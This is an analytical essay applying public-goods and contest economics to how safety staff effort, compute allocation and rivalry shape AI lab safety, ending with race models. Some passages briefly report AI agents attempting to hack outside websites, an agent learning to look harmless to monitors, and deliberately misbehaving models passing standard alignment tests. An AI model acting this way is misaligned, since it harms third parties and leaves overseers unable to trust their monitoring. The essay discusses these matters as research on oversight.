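# How the work of safety staff affects the safety of competing AI labs

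## How a lab's safety depends on its staff and its rivals

A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each lab has a safety team, made up of the people whose main job is to make its systems safe. They try to prevent harms ranging from misuse by criminals to loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. A lab with more or better safety staff may well be safer, but that conclusion depends on two steps, and either can fail.

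Inside a lab, the efforts of individual people combine into a safety capacity, meaning what the staff could do for safety, given their number, skill, time, authority and compute (the chips and electricity that AI work runs on). Competition between labs influences how much of that capacity a lab uses and how fast it builds the systems that its safety staff have to keep safe. The result is the safety outcome, meaning how likely the lab's development or deployment of AI is to cause serious harm. Suppose a safety team needs six weeks to test a new model thoroughly, and a rival is about to release a similar one. If the lab's leaders allow two weeks, the team is as capable as before but has only a third of the testing time it needs.

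### Who does the work

Safety staff do several different jobs. Alignment researchers look for ways to train models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for bad behaviour, and their results inform the decision whether to release it, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. Other staff build safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests and monitors that watch what a model does. Security staff protect the models and the lab's computers from thieves and, increasingly, from the lab's own AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). When something still goes wrong, incident responders contain the damage and look for the cause.

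A lab's safety also depends on people outside the safety team, and on the large amount of work that AI now does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, says that AI agents write more than 90 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase. Agents also generate the environments in which labs test their models, and they filter and summarise the test results before a person sees them. Chief executives, chief scientists, and safety and security committees still make the most important decisions, including those about release. A safety team can do its job and produce a damning test result, but the lab may be no safer if the team has no influence over these decision-makers.

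Leaders also allocate the lab's compute, which affects safety as surely as the safety team's work does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides this compute among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers. All three need the same chips, so chips used for safety research neither earn money nor advance the lab's models. The paper's illustrative baseline gives 50 percent to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety.

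### Three ways for efforts to combine

Economists studying public goods developed terms for how individual efforts combine into a shared result. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped produce it. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered two alternatives, in which only the largest contribution counts or only the smallest.

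In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian later applied the same three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on teams of programmers and administrators. This is about as close as the older economics comes to describing an AI lab. Varian explains the rules with the example of a city defended by walls. If the city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the work the builders put in, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall is higher in some places than in others, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best builder.

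A rule of this kind is called an aggregation rule. Under the total-effort rule, which economists also call "perfect substitutes", the result depends on the sum of all efforts. Under the best-shot rule it depends only on the highest effort, and under the weakest-link rule only on the lowest. If three people put in efforts of 8, 4 and 2, their team's result is 14 under total effort, 8 under best shot and 2 under weakest link. The table also shows what happens when one of the three works harder.

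| Rule | Efforts of 8, 4 and 2 | The 8 rises to 10 | The 2 rises to 4 | Possible safety task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 14 | 16 | 16 | Finding bugs |
| Best shot | 8 | 10 | 8 | A research breakthrough |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 4 | Configuring every test environment |

Bug finding looks like a case of total effort because a fault that someone has found and fixed is gone, whoever found it. Even here the sum is a little generous, since two testers will sometimes find the same fault. A research breakthrough looks like a case of best shot. If one researcher discovers how to train models that never deceive their users, the lab benefits just as much when forty colleagues tried and failed. (Against this, the one who succeeds has often learned from the forty where not to look.)

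The weakest link is most likely to be a test environment, a closed-off computer system in which staff let a model act freely to see what it does. If one environment out of twenty has an open connection to the internet, careful work on the other nineteen does not close it. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies, so the danger is realistic. But a lab that also monitors its network traffic has a second barrier, so its safety does not depend entirely on whoever puts in the least effort.

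All three matches are hypotheses based on how the tasks look from outside, not on measurements of how work combines in any lab. Varian adds that many systems mix the rules, which seems very likely for something as complicated as a lab. Suppose the same three people do all three tasks, and the tasks could be scored on a common scale, with bug finding at 14, research at 8 and the test environments at 2. If the lab's safety depends only on its lowest-scoring task, its safety is 2, and more bug finding won't raise it. If the three tasks guard against separate harms of similar size, any improvement in bug finding adds fully to the lab's safety. An argument about what more safety staff would achieve therefore needs one rule for how work combines within each task and another for how the tasks combine across the lab.

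### Free riding, equilibrium and contests

The efforts of 8, 4 and 2 came out of thin air. Real people choose how hard to work, partly by looking at what others do, and game theory is the study of such choices. Varian's model of them is short. Let *F* be the team's result under one of the three rules, *P*(*F*) the probability that the system works, *v* what a working system is worth to one member, *x* that member's effort and *c* the cost of each unit of it. The member's expected payoff is

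*P*(*F*) × *v* − *c* × *x*.

The whole team shares the benefit in the first term, but each member alone bears the effort in the second. This tempts members to free ride, which means giving less effort because the effort of others already yields the shared benefit. A free rider need not be lazy. A researcher who sees that two good colleagues are already checking a safeguard, and writes a paper instead, is free riding in the economists' sense but may be using the time well.

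A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose all three members of a team put an effort of 2 into a weakest-link task, and none would prefer to do less. If one member alone went up to 5, they would work harder but the result would stay at 2, so no one has a reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium even if all three would be happier with everyone at 5, because "equilibrium" means only that the situation is stable. The theory of teams is mainly about which equilibria each rule produces and how much free riding comes with them.

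In a contest, rivals put in effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Sheremeta (2011) studies contests between teams in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*. A team's probability of winning is its own performance divided by the two teams' combined performance. If the rival team performs at 8, a team whose members make efforts of 8, 4 and 2 has a 64 percent (14/22) chance of winning when its performance is the sum of those efforts (total effort), 50 percent when it is the highest (best shot), and 20 percent when it is the lowest (weakest link).

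In Sheremeta's contests, the team's effort wins the prize. AI labs compete largely for commercial leadership, and safety work may do little to win that. It may even slow a lab down, because it takes up chips, people and time, though it can also help where customers want a model they can trust. The finding that rivalry makes teams work harder therefore applies to effort that helps them win, and it may not hold for safety work.

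### What rivals change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the basic reason to expect competition to make labs less safe. A lab that speeds up gets the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger, and the rest falls on others. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and roughly one in seven of them discusses the idea that race incentives make safety a collective action problem. Researchers who take up this idea largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and they disagree mainly about whether developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable. Their agreement is some evidence that competition reduces safety, but it doesn't show by how much.

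A race between AI developers isn't necessarily dangerous. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, points out that a race might just bring useful AI sooner. They argue that the danger arises when a developer's own interest in speed conflicts with the common interest in safety.

Anthropic made its plans for a stock-market listing public in October 2026. In its filing, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic would slow the general pace of development only together with the rest of the industry. That position is compatible with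 the delay, because a lab can accept some delay for safety and still refuse one that would let rivals pass it. The filing is the company's own account, written for investors, and the delay does not show how much more time the safety staff would have wanted.

### Inputs, activities and outcomes

Most of the available data on safety work cover its inputs, which are people, compute and money. Activities are what staff do with those inputs, such as running tests or reading records. Outcomes are the harm that a lab avoids as a result.

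OpenAI's best-known safety promise was about an input. In 2023 it pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, as Gan recalls in the paper on compute. Such a pledge provides no input until the chips arrive. Someone must then decide what counts as safety research, which Gan notes is hard for outsiders to tell from capability research. Some honest safety work also makes models more capable.

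In Gan's race model, half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. A lab that quadruples this share therefore doubles only the second half and learns 1.5 times as fast. Gan assumes this relation rather than measuring it, and a steeper curve would make the same 20 percent look more effective.

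Activity data are a more direct measure, but they are still hard to interpret. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity per week, and people read about 50 of these. Those 50 may include nearly everything that matters if the monitors and filters rank the flags well, but even 5,000 might not be enough if an agent has learned to look harmless. The amount of pre-release testing is similarly hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so a lab could run ten times as many of those tests and learn very little.

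People care about safety outcomes, but almost nobody can observe them. Measuring the harm a safety team prevented would require knowing what would have happened with a different team. The worst outcomes have also never occurred. A year without incidents at a lab might reflect excellent staff, weak models, or luck.

Each kind of evidence is limited. Mathematical models of teams and races establish which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. Gan presents the numbers in the race model as a scenario, not as estimates for any lab. In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe real choices and observe effort directly, which Sheremeta considers difficult in the field, where performance also depends on ability and chance. Experiments can also contradict theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models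 of Public Goods*, start from the observation that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. But playing a game for modest sums is very different from being a safety researcher a week before a release. Counts of staff and publications describe the actual labs, but only their inputs. Studies of organisations and the labs' own documents can establish who has the authority to stop a release, at least on paper. Case reports can trace one failure from its cause to the harm it did, but each covers a single lab at a single moment, and near misses caught by a good engineer are rarely reported.

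## Theory of teams: when the total, the best or the weakest effort decides

Calculating payoffs from Varian's formula also requires an assumption about how quickly effort makes a system reliable. Varian assumes that each extra unit of effort helps, but less than the one before. The function *P*(*F*) = *F*/(1 + *F*) has this property and keeps the arithmetic simple. The system has a 50 percent chance of working when *F* is 1, 80 percent when *F* is 4 and 90 percent when *F* is 9. This function and the values below are only illustrations, but Varian's conclusions hold for any function of the same general shape.

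Suppose two members of a safety team maintain a filter that blocks harmful requests. The lead values a working filter at 100, a colleague values it at 36, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. A member working alone continues until the gain from one more unit of effort falls to its cost, *c*. For a member who values a working filter at *v*, this happens when the result, *F*, satisfies *v*/(1 + *F*)² = *c*, or *F* = √(*v*/*c*) − 1. So the lead wants a result of 9 and the colleague wants 5.

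### Who works when there is no rival

When total effort decides the outcome, the lead puts in 9 and the colleague nothing. Splitting the work, say 4 from the lead and 5 from the colleague, isn't stable. At a total of 9, the colleague's last unit of effort gains the colleague only 0.36 and costs 1, so the colleague cuts back and the lead fills the gap. Varian finds that in any pair, the member with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides.

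Under the weakest-link rule, neither member gains by working harder than the other, so they put in equal effort. Any equal level of effort from 0 to 5 is a Nash equilibrium. Both members prefer 5 to anything lower, and Varian thinks it natural to expect that outcome. At that level the filter works 83 percent of the time. The member with the lower ratio of benefit to cost limits its reliability, however keen the lead is.

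Varian is too quick to treat best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the keenest member doing the work, because under best shot a less keen member can end up doing it instead. Suppose the colleague has already put in 5. If the lead does nothing, the filter has an 83 percent chance of working, which is worth 83 to the lead. Since only the highest effort counts, the lead's best alternative is to put in 9 alone, for a payoff of 90 − 9 = 81. So the lead stays idle, and the colleague has no reason to stop. Under total effort, the lead would add 4 to the colleague's 5, because the payoff of 90 − 4 = 86 is higher than the 83 from doing nothing.

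Varian then asks which efforts would maximise the two members' combined payoff.

| Rule | Efforts in equilibrium (lead, colleague) | Chance the filter works | Chance at the pair's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 9, 0 | 90% | 91% |
| Best shot | 9, 0 or 0, 5 | 90% or 83% | 91% |
| Weakest link | equal, anywhere from 0 to 5 | at most 83% | 88% |

When total effort decides, too little work always gets done, because the lead ignores what a better filter is worth to the colleague. The wrong person may also do the work. If effort cost the colleague only 0.5 a unit, the colleague's ratio of benefit to cost would be 72, still below the lead's 100, so the lead would still do everything, although the colleague could do it for half the cost. The optimum is lower in the weakest-link case than in the total-effort case because every improvement takes work from both of them.

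Economists call this benchmark the "social optimum", but here it counts only the interests of two people. If a failed filter also harms the public, even the efforts in the last column are too low.

### Adding people to the team

Suppose the team has several identical members who each value the filter at 100. Varian shows that under total effort, their combined effort in equilibrium is the same however many there are, so four members put in 9 between them, just as one would alone. But the optimum rises from 9 to 19, because four people now benefit. A lab that hired three more such people would therefore have the same filter and fall further short of the optimum. Under weakest link, the best equilibrium and the optimum are both 9 for a team of any size, so free riding isn't the problem there.

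Recruits are rarely identical, though. If a lab draws them at random, a larger team is more likely to contain both an unusually keen member and an unusually reluctant one. The keen member matters under total effort, where a recruit with a benefit-cost ratio of 144 would raise the result from 9 to 11. The reluctant member matters under weakest link, where a recruit with a ratio of 16 would lower everyone's effort to 3. Varian concludes that total-effort systems become more reliable as teams grow, while weakest-link systems become less reliable.

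These results are extreme partly because they assume that each unit of effort is as hard as the last. For real people, the tenth hour of a working day is harder than the first. When effort gets harder as it increases, members who care less still contribute something, as Sheremeta notes for team contests. Suppose the burden of a member's next unit equals the effort that member has already made. One member who values the filter at 100 then puts in 4 units, for 80 percent reliability, and four such members put in about 6.7 between them, for 87 percent. Each does less than half of what they would do alone, so free riding is still substantial, but the extra members do raise reliability. This version seems much more believable for a safety team.

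Rising costs might also explain why Varian disagrees with Hirshleifer, who introduced the three rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) finds that people underprovide a public good most under best shot, less under total effort, and much less still under weakest link. In Varian's model, best shot is no worse than total effort, but one person does all the work under either rule. Where several people would have contributed under total effort, best shot wastes all but the largest contribution.

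Hirshleifer also uses the weakest-link model to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Staff responding to a serious incident at a lab may be in a similar position. During routine testing, they have much less sense that the outcome depends on each of them.

Managers can change the outcome without hiring anyone, for example by changing the order of work. Under total effort, if the lead goes first and the colleague can see the result, the lead may do nothing, knowing that the colleague will then put in 5. Doing nothing is worth 83 to the lead, compared with 81 for doing the whole job, but it lowers the filter's reliability from 90 to 83 percent. Varian advises letting the person with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. Under weakest link, working in sequence helps whoever goes first. That person knows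 the second will match their effort up to a point, so both put in 5 and the worse equilibria disappear.

Penalties also have to suit the rule. Under total effort, Varian would fine the member who can prevent a failure most easily, by an amount equal to the losses the failure causes everyone else. This doesn't work in general under weakest link, where he proposes a standard of due care and a penalty only for those who fall below it. With a standard, everyone also knows which of the many equilibria to aim for. In a lab, a checklist for setting up test environments, with a named person signing each one, would serve roughly the same purpose.

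### Checks in a chain and checks in layers

So far, this section has treated the team's result as a single number. But safety work often consists of separate checks that can each succeed or fail, and overall reliability then depends on how the checks are combined.

Suppose a safe release requires five steps, each of which works 95 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all five work about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). The weakest-link rule, which rates the release by its worst step, would give 95 percent and badly overstate its safety. The rule is a good approximation only when one step is far worse than the others. If four steps work 99 percent of the time and one works 50 percent, all five work 48 percent of the time, and nearly all the possible improvement would come from fixing the bad step.

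Layers work the other way, because only one of them has to succeed. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, only 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Three mediocre monitors therefore appear to equal one that catches 99.9 percent of attacks. This is the main attraction of defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers behind one another.

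A shared cause of failure removes most of this benefit. Suppose each layer still misses 10 percent of attacks, but a tenth of those misses come from a flaw all three share, such as a blind spot in the AI model underlying all three monitors. Then 1 percent of attacks pass every layer because of that flaw. Each layer independently misses about 9 percent of the rest, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The combined miss rate is 1.07 percent, almost eleven times the earlier figure. A fourth layer with the same flaw would only lower it to 1.01 percent, while finding and fixing the flaw would cut it by a factor of ten or more.

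In a chain, by contrast, shared causes of failure make the release safer. If the five steps always failed on the same occasions, the release would be safe 95 percent of the time instead of 77. When failures overlap completely, the simple rules apply again, so a chain is as good as its worst step and a set of layers is as good as its best layer. The three layers would then miss 10 percent, the same as any one of them. Anyone who multiplies small miss rates to argue that a lab is safe therefore has to show that the layers fail for different reasons, and separate records of each layer's performance can't show that.

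People can also cause shared failures, because they respond to one another. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable when people free ride. For example, suppose one reviewer misses 10 percent of faults. If a second reviewer joins, and each relies on the other and now misses 35 percent, together they miss about 12 percent, which is worse than the first reviewer alone, even though their mistakes are independent. The lab is worse off only if each reviewer misses more than about 32 percent, so they would have to become quite careless.

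### A rival enters

In Sheremeta's contests, a team with performance *X* beats a rival with performance *Y* with probability *X*/(*X* + *Y*). Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. Every member of the winning team gets the full prize, however little effort they made.

A member who values the prize at *v* expects *v* × *X*/(*X* + *Y*) minus their own effort. One more unit of performance raises the chance of winning by *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)², so the member stops when *v* × *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)² = 1. If the active member of the rival team values the prize at *w*, that person stops when *w* × *X*/(*X* + *Y*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *X*/*Y* = *v*/*w*, and solving them gives

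*X* = *v*²*w*/(*v* + *w*)² and *Y* = *vw*²/(*v* + *w*)².

Sheremeta applies this to teams of three in which one strong member values the prize at 60 and two weak members value it at 30 ("strong" and "weak" refer only to how much they want to win). When two such teams compete on total effort, each strong member puts in 60³/120² = 15. With 15 on each side, another unit of effort would gain a weak member only 30 × 15/30² = 0.5, less than the unit is worth, so the weak members put in nothing. Each team wins half the time.

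The economist Kyung Hwan Baik showed that, in general, when total effort decides, only the member who values the prize most puts in any effort. Adding ten more members who value the prize at 30 would change nothing, but adding one who values it at 90 would. The result depends on constant costs, as in Varian's model, and on the strong member having enough hours. If neither strong member could manage more than 5 units of effort, the weak members of each team would add 2.5 between them, bringing the team to 7.5, beyond which another unit is worth less than 1 to them. Safety researchers are short of time, so even in theory it is hard to believe that everyone but the keenest would contribute nothing. Sheremeta's weak players also contributed substantially in the laboratory.

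When the weakest effort decides, as in Lee (2012), team members match each other's efforts, nobody free rides, and the members who value the prize least play the decisive role. For the two teams here, the formula gives the weak members' preferred effort as 30³/60² = 7.5. The strong members have no reason to exceed that, so in one equilibrium everyone puts in 7.5. There are many others. If all six players put in 5, for example, no one gains by doing more alone, and anyone who did less would lose more from their team's lower chance of winning than they saved in effort. Lee shows that only one equilibrium is coalition-proof, meaning roughly that no group of players could agree on a change that benefits them and then stick to it. In Sheremeta's contest, that is the equilibrium at 7.5.

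The outcome at 7.5 is best for each team only if it takes the other team's effort as given. All six players would be better off at 5, because each team would still win half the time with less effort. Much of the effort in a contest cancels out in this way.

### Why the strongest member may stay idle

Under best shot, efforts of 15, 0 and 0 are again an equilibrium, and the best one for each team, but there are others, as in the filter example. Suppose one weak member of each team puts in 7.5 and everyone else puts in nothing. A strong member then has an even chance of a prize worth 60, an expected gain of 30 for no effort. Because only the highest effort on a team counts, the strong member could improve the odds only by putting in more than 7.5, which would make the colleague's effort redundant. The best such effort is about 13.7, which wins 65 percent of the time, but the expected gain,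 net of effort, is only 25, so the strong member does better by putting in nothing.

*Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) works out in general when the team member who values the prize most can stay idle. In any equilibrium, at most one member of each team is active. With two teams, the member who values the prize most can leave the work to an active colleague if they value it at no more than (1 + √*p*)² times what that colleague does, where *p* is the team's chance of winning with that colleague active. In an even contest (*p* = 1/2), the limit is about 2.9 times. Since *p* can't exceed 1, a member who values the prize more than four times as much as any colleague will never leave the work to them.

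Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that a contest's designer can prevent the perverse equilibria by choosing the stakes. In a safety team it may be simpler to agree in advance who will attempt the hard problem. The best-shot model also leaves out a good reason for several people to try. In the model, effort is certain to produce performance, which makes a second attempt a waste, but in research nobody knows beforehand whose attempt will succeed.

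### A team with one enthusiast

Sheremeta also has two different teams compete. The members of one value the prize at 90, 15 and 15, and the members of the other at 60, 30 and 30, as before. Both teams' values add up to 120, but one member accounts for most of the first team's total. The table gives the efforts in each team's best equilibrium.

| Rule | Each 60/30/30 team when two of them meet | 90/15/15 team | 60/30/30 team facing it | Chance that the 90/15/15 team wins |
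|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15, 0, 0 | 21.6, 0, 0 | 14.4, 0, 0 | 60% |
| Best shot | 15, 0, 0 | 21.6, 0, 0 | 14.4, 0, 0 | 60% |
| Weakest link | 7.5 each | 3.3 each | 6.7 each | 33% |

The enthusiast, at 90, wins the contest under total effort and best shot but is nearly useless under weakest link, because the two teammates at 15 hold the team back. Under best shot, the enthusiast can't be idle, because 90 is six times 15, but the rival team's strong member can be idle. If a colleague at 30 does the work instead, the 90/15/15 team wins 75 percent of the time.

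Sheremeta concludes that a company with a fixed pot of bonuses should give the manager the largest one if only the best performance counts. But he thinks a large bonus for the manager may often be a mistake, because most real contests require coordination or a high joint effort.

### Between the extremes

Hardly any team's work follows one of the three rules exactly. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010), in *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, cover the ground between total effort and weakest link with a single formula. For three members, the team's performance is

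*q* = (*x*₁^γ + *x*₂^γ + *x*₃^γ)^(1/γ).

The number γ (gamma) measures how well one member's effort can substitute for another's. At γ = 1, the formula gives the sum of all efforts. As γ falls far below zero, the result approaches the smallest effort.

In equilibrium, a team's chance of winning depends on its members' values of the prize, combined into one number, *V* = (*v*₁^*a* + *v*₂^*a* + *v*₃^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *a* = γ/(1 − γ). A team with *V* facing a rival with *W* wins with probability *V*/(*V* + *W*). As γ approaches 1, *V* approaches the highest value in the team, and the 90/15/15 team's chance of winning approaches 60 percent, the same figure as before. At γ = ½, *V* is the sum of the values, which is 120 for both teams, so each has an even chance. At γ = −1 the 90/15/15 team's chance is 39 percent, and it approaches 37 percent as γ falls further.

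That last figure would be 33 percent if almost-weakest-link teams behaved like exact weakest-link teams in their best equilibrium, but they don't. The gap is wider still in the contest between two 60/30/30 teams. The best equilibrium under the exact rule has everyone at 7.5, while the almost-weakest-link rule has only one equilibrium, with everyone close to 3. Effort is lower because each member has less influence on the result. Under the exact rule, if all three members make equal effort and one then drops by a unit, the team's result falls by a whole unit. Under the almost-weakest-link rule, a small change by one member moves the result by only a fraction of that change. The three members' fractions add up to one, so nobody receives the full return on their effort. Work in a lab is at best nearly weakest-link, which is a reason not to assume that a safety team will reach the best equilibrium,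 although Sheremeta's subjects, who played the exact game, averaged close to 7.5.

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2013) show in *Contests with Group-Specific Public Goods and Complementarities in Efforts* that making team members depend on each other does not always reduce free riding. If the teams are equal in size and everyone within a team values the prize equally, the degree of dependence (γ) has no effect on effort. If members value the prize differently, greater dependence evens out their efforts but, according to the published version of the paper, also lowers the team's chance of winning. A manager who makes every researcher's work depend on every other's may therefore get a fairer division of labour but a worse result.

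Their results on team size are more fragile. If everyone values the prize equally, a team of twenty beats a team of ten 67 percent of the time at γ = ½, but only 20 percent of the time at γ = −1. The larger team's disadvantage at γ = −1 comes mostly from the formula, so it is not a strong argument against hiring. When everyone's effort is 10, ten people produce a performance of 1 and twenty people produce 0.5, so adding members lowers performance even if they work as hard as everyone else. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel point out that a rescaled formula would remove this property, though it would no longer turn into weakest link at the extreme.

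### Attackers and defenders

A lab's security staff face opponents who try to make their work fail. Varian models one defender against one attacker, where the chance that the system holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the defender does just enough to make attacking pointless, and the attacker gives up. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to work at full capacity and still faces attacks.

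When both sides are teams, a different rule may apply to each. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study defenders under weakest link and attackers under best shot, because an intruder needs only one way in and the defenders must close them all. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Derek Clark and Kai Konrad had already treated attack as best shot in a 2007 model of terrorism. When all the players value success equally, Chowdhury and Topolyan find a single coalition-proof equilibrium, except for which attacker does the work. When the attackers value success differently, the one who values it most may leave the work to one who values it less.

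Suppose the defence holds with probability *X*/(*X* + *Y*). If three defenders face three attackers and all six value success at 60, each defender puts in 15, while one attacker puts in 15 and the others nothing. The odds are even, but the defenders have put in 45 in total and the attackers only 15. If the values on each team are instead 60, 30 and 30, the defenders at 30 limit the defence to 6.7, the attacker at 60 puts in 13.3, and the defence holds only 33 percent of the time. (If the attackers leave the job to a member at 30, the odds are even again.) As with the test environments, a second barrier would make this result less severe.

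### Effort that wins and effort that slows

Contest theory suits the engineers who make a lab's models more capable, but safety work may slow a lab down instead of helping it win. The speed cost of safety is the progress in the race that a lab gives up for one more unit of safety. In the models above this cost is negative, which means that more safety speeds a lab up.

*Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) models contests in which team members can reduce their own side's chances. It starts from the example of regions competing for a new airport, which some residents want and others dread. A region's effective effort is the sum of its residents' efforts to win minus the sum of their efforts to lose, with the efforts to lose weighted by how well they work. Suppose the keenest supporter in each region values winning at 60, and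 efforts to win and to lose are equally powerful. Opponents whom winning would harm by 30 or less then do nothing, because they can't overcome the keenest supporter. If the worst-harmed person in each region would be harmed by 120 or more, the supporters give up and each region competes to lose.

Safety staff resemble the airport's opponents only in that their work slows the lab down. They usually want their lab to do well, and to do so safely. The slowdown is a side effect of work they value for another reason. Baik and Lee's threshold may apply to a researcher who thinks the race itself is a disaster, but it applies poorly to someone who wants two more weeks of testing.

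Varian's model fits better if what each member loses by working on safety includes the lab's lower chance of winning the race. Suppose the lead who values a working filter at 100 and loses 1 for each unit of effort also values the lab's victory at 60, perhaps through shares in the company, and each lab has 15 units of progress. Losing a unit of progress then sets the lead back by 60 × 15/30² = 1. If each unit of safety takes away a unit of progress, the lead loses 2 instead of 1 for each unit of safety effort. With both labs' progress held fixed, the lead now wants a result of about 6 rather than 9, and the filter's reliability falls from 90 to 86 percent. If the lead values victory at 180, the loss per unit is 4 and the reliability is 80 percent.

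Varian's account of who works and who free rides still holds with this change. Under total effort, the job still falls to the member with the best ratio of benefit to cost, but the cost now includes what that member would lose if the lab fell behind. A colleague who values the filter at only 60 and owns no shares would take over from a lead with a stake of 180. Under weakest link, the member with the worst ratio still sets the limit, and that member may now be a skilled engineer with a great deal of stock and a launch date. The strongest person may still stay idle, as could happen in the filter example even without a rival. The arithmetic of chains and layers doesn't depend on motives, although motives affect the figures that go into it.

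The contest predictions do not carry over to lab safety. The efforts of 15 and 7.5 and the winning chances of 60 and 33 percent describe work on the race, not how safe a lab would be. Rivalry also has a different effect. In a contest without a rival, the smallest effort is sure to win, so nobody has a reason to do more. A safety team has plenty to do whether or not another lab exists, and a closer race can mean that the lab gives up more for that work. Sheremeta's advice about spreading bonuses concerns rewards for winning, and in a lab such rewards mean that everyone who receives them gives up more for safety.

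Contests also reward only relative performance. If both teams double their effort, each still wins half the time and the extra work is wasted, whereas if two labs double their safety effort, both become safer. The usual complaint that contests cause too much effort is therefore the reverse of what is true for safety.

Where safety helps a lab compete, for example because a hospital will only buy a model that has passed strict tests, part of the contest theory applies again. Safety work then slows the lab less and may even speed it up, and rivalry can lead labs to do more of it. Rivalry would favour safety that customers can see, which might include a filter that makes a chatbot polite but probably not research on whether a future model would deceive its developers.

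The contest models describe security best, because attackers and defenders work directly against each other. Attackers need only one opening while defenders must close them all, whether or not security helps the lab win its race. Security work still slows the lab, however, and doesn't slow the attackers. If closing every opening delays a release, the pressure to ship weakens the defence while a more valuable model attracts stronger attacks.

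All these models also leave out managers. Nobody in them receives a salary, takes instructions or fears dismissal, and each person decides alone how much effort to make. A lab can assign the dull configuration work to a named person and check that it was done, which removes much of the free riding that Varian and Baik predict. But managers can't so easily remove their own stake in winning, and they decide how much time the safety team gets.

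## Race models: how rivalry changes the safety a lab chooses

Models of AI races cover managers' decisions about safety but leave out the staff. They treat each lab as a single decision-maker that chooses how careful to be, knowing that care slows it down. The models differ most over whose carelessness can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, the safety of the other labs is irrelevant, but if any lab can, even the most careful lab may achieve little on its own.

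### When only the winner's safety counts

Later race models often draw on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, *n* labs race to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. The lab then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

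A working AI is worth 1 to the lab that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, the lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the labs don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each unit of safety always slows a lab by the same amount, taking one unit off its score. The parameter *μ*, which can vary, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At *μ* = 0.5, the least capable lab can match the most capable lab's score by being 0.5 less safe.

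The labs' choices depend on what they know about one another. Take two labs, with *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, and suppose that neither knows any capability, not even its own. Both then choose the same safety, and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a lab's chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the lab gains *es* by winning instead of losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the lab wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Labs stop cutting when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or

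*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. In the example *s* is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

If each lab knows only its own capability, stronger labs choose more safety, because they can afford it. The equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *c*/1.5 here. On average the more capable of the two labs has a capability of 1/3, and it always wins. Its safety is then about 0.22 and the risk is 78 percent. For *μ* below *en* − *e* + 1, the general formula is

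risk = 1 − (*μ* × *n*)/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

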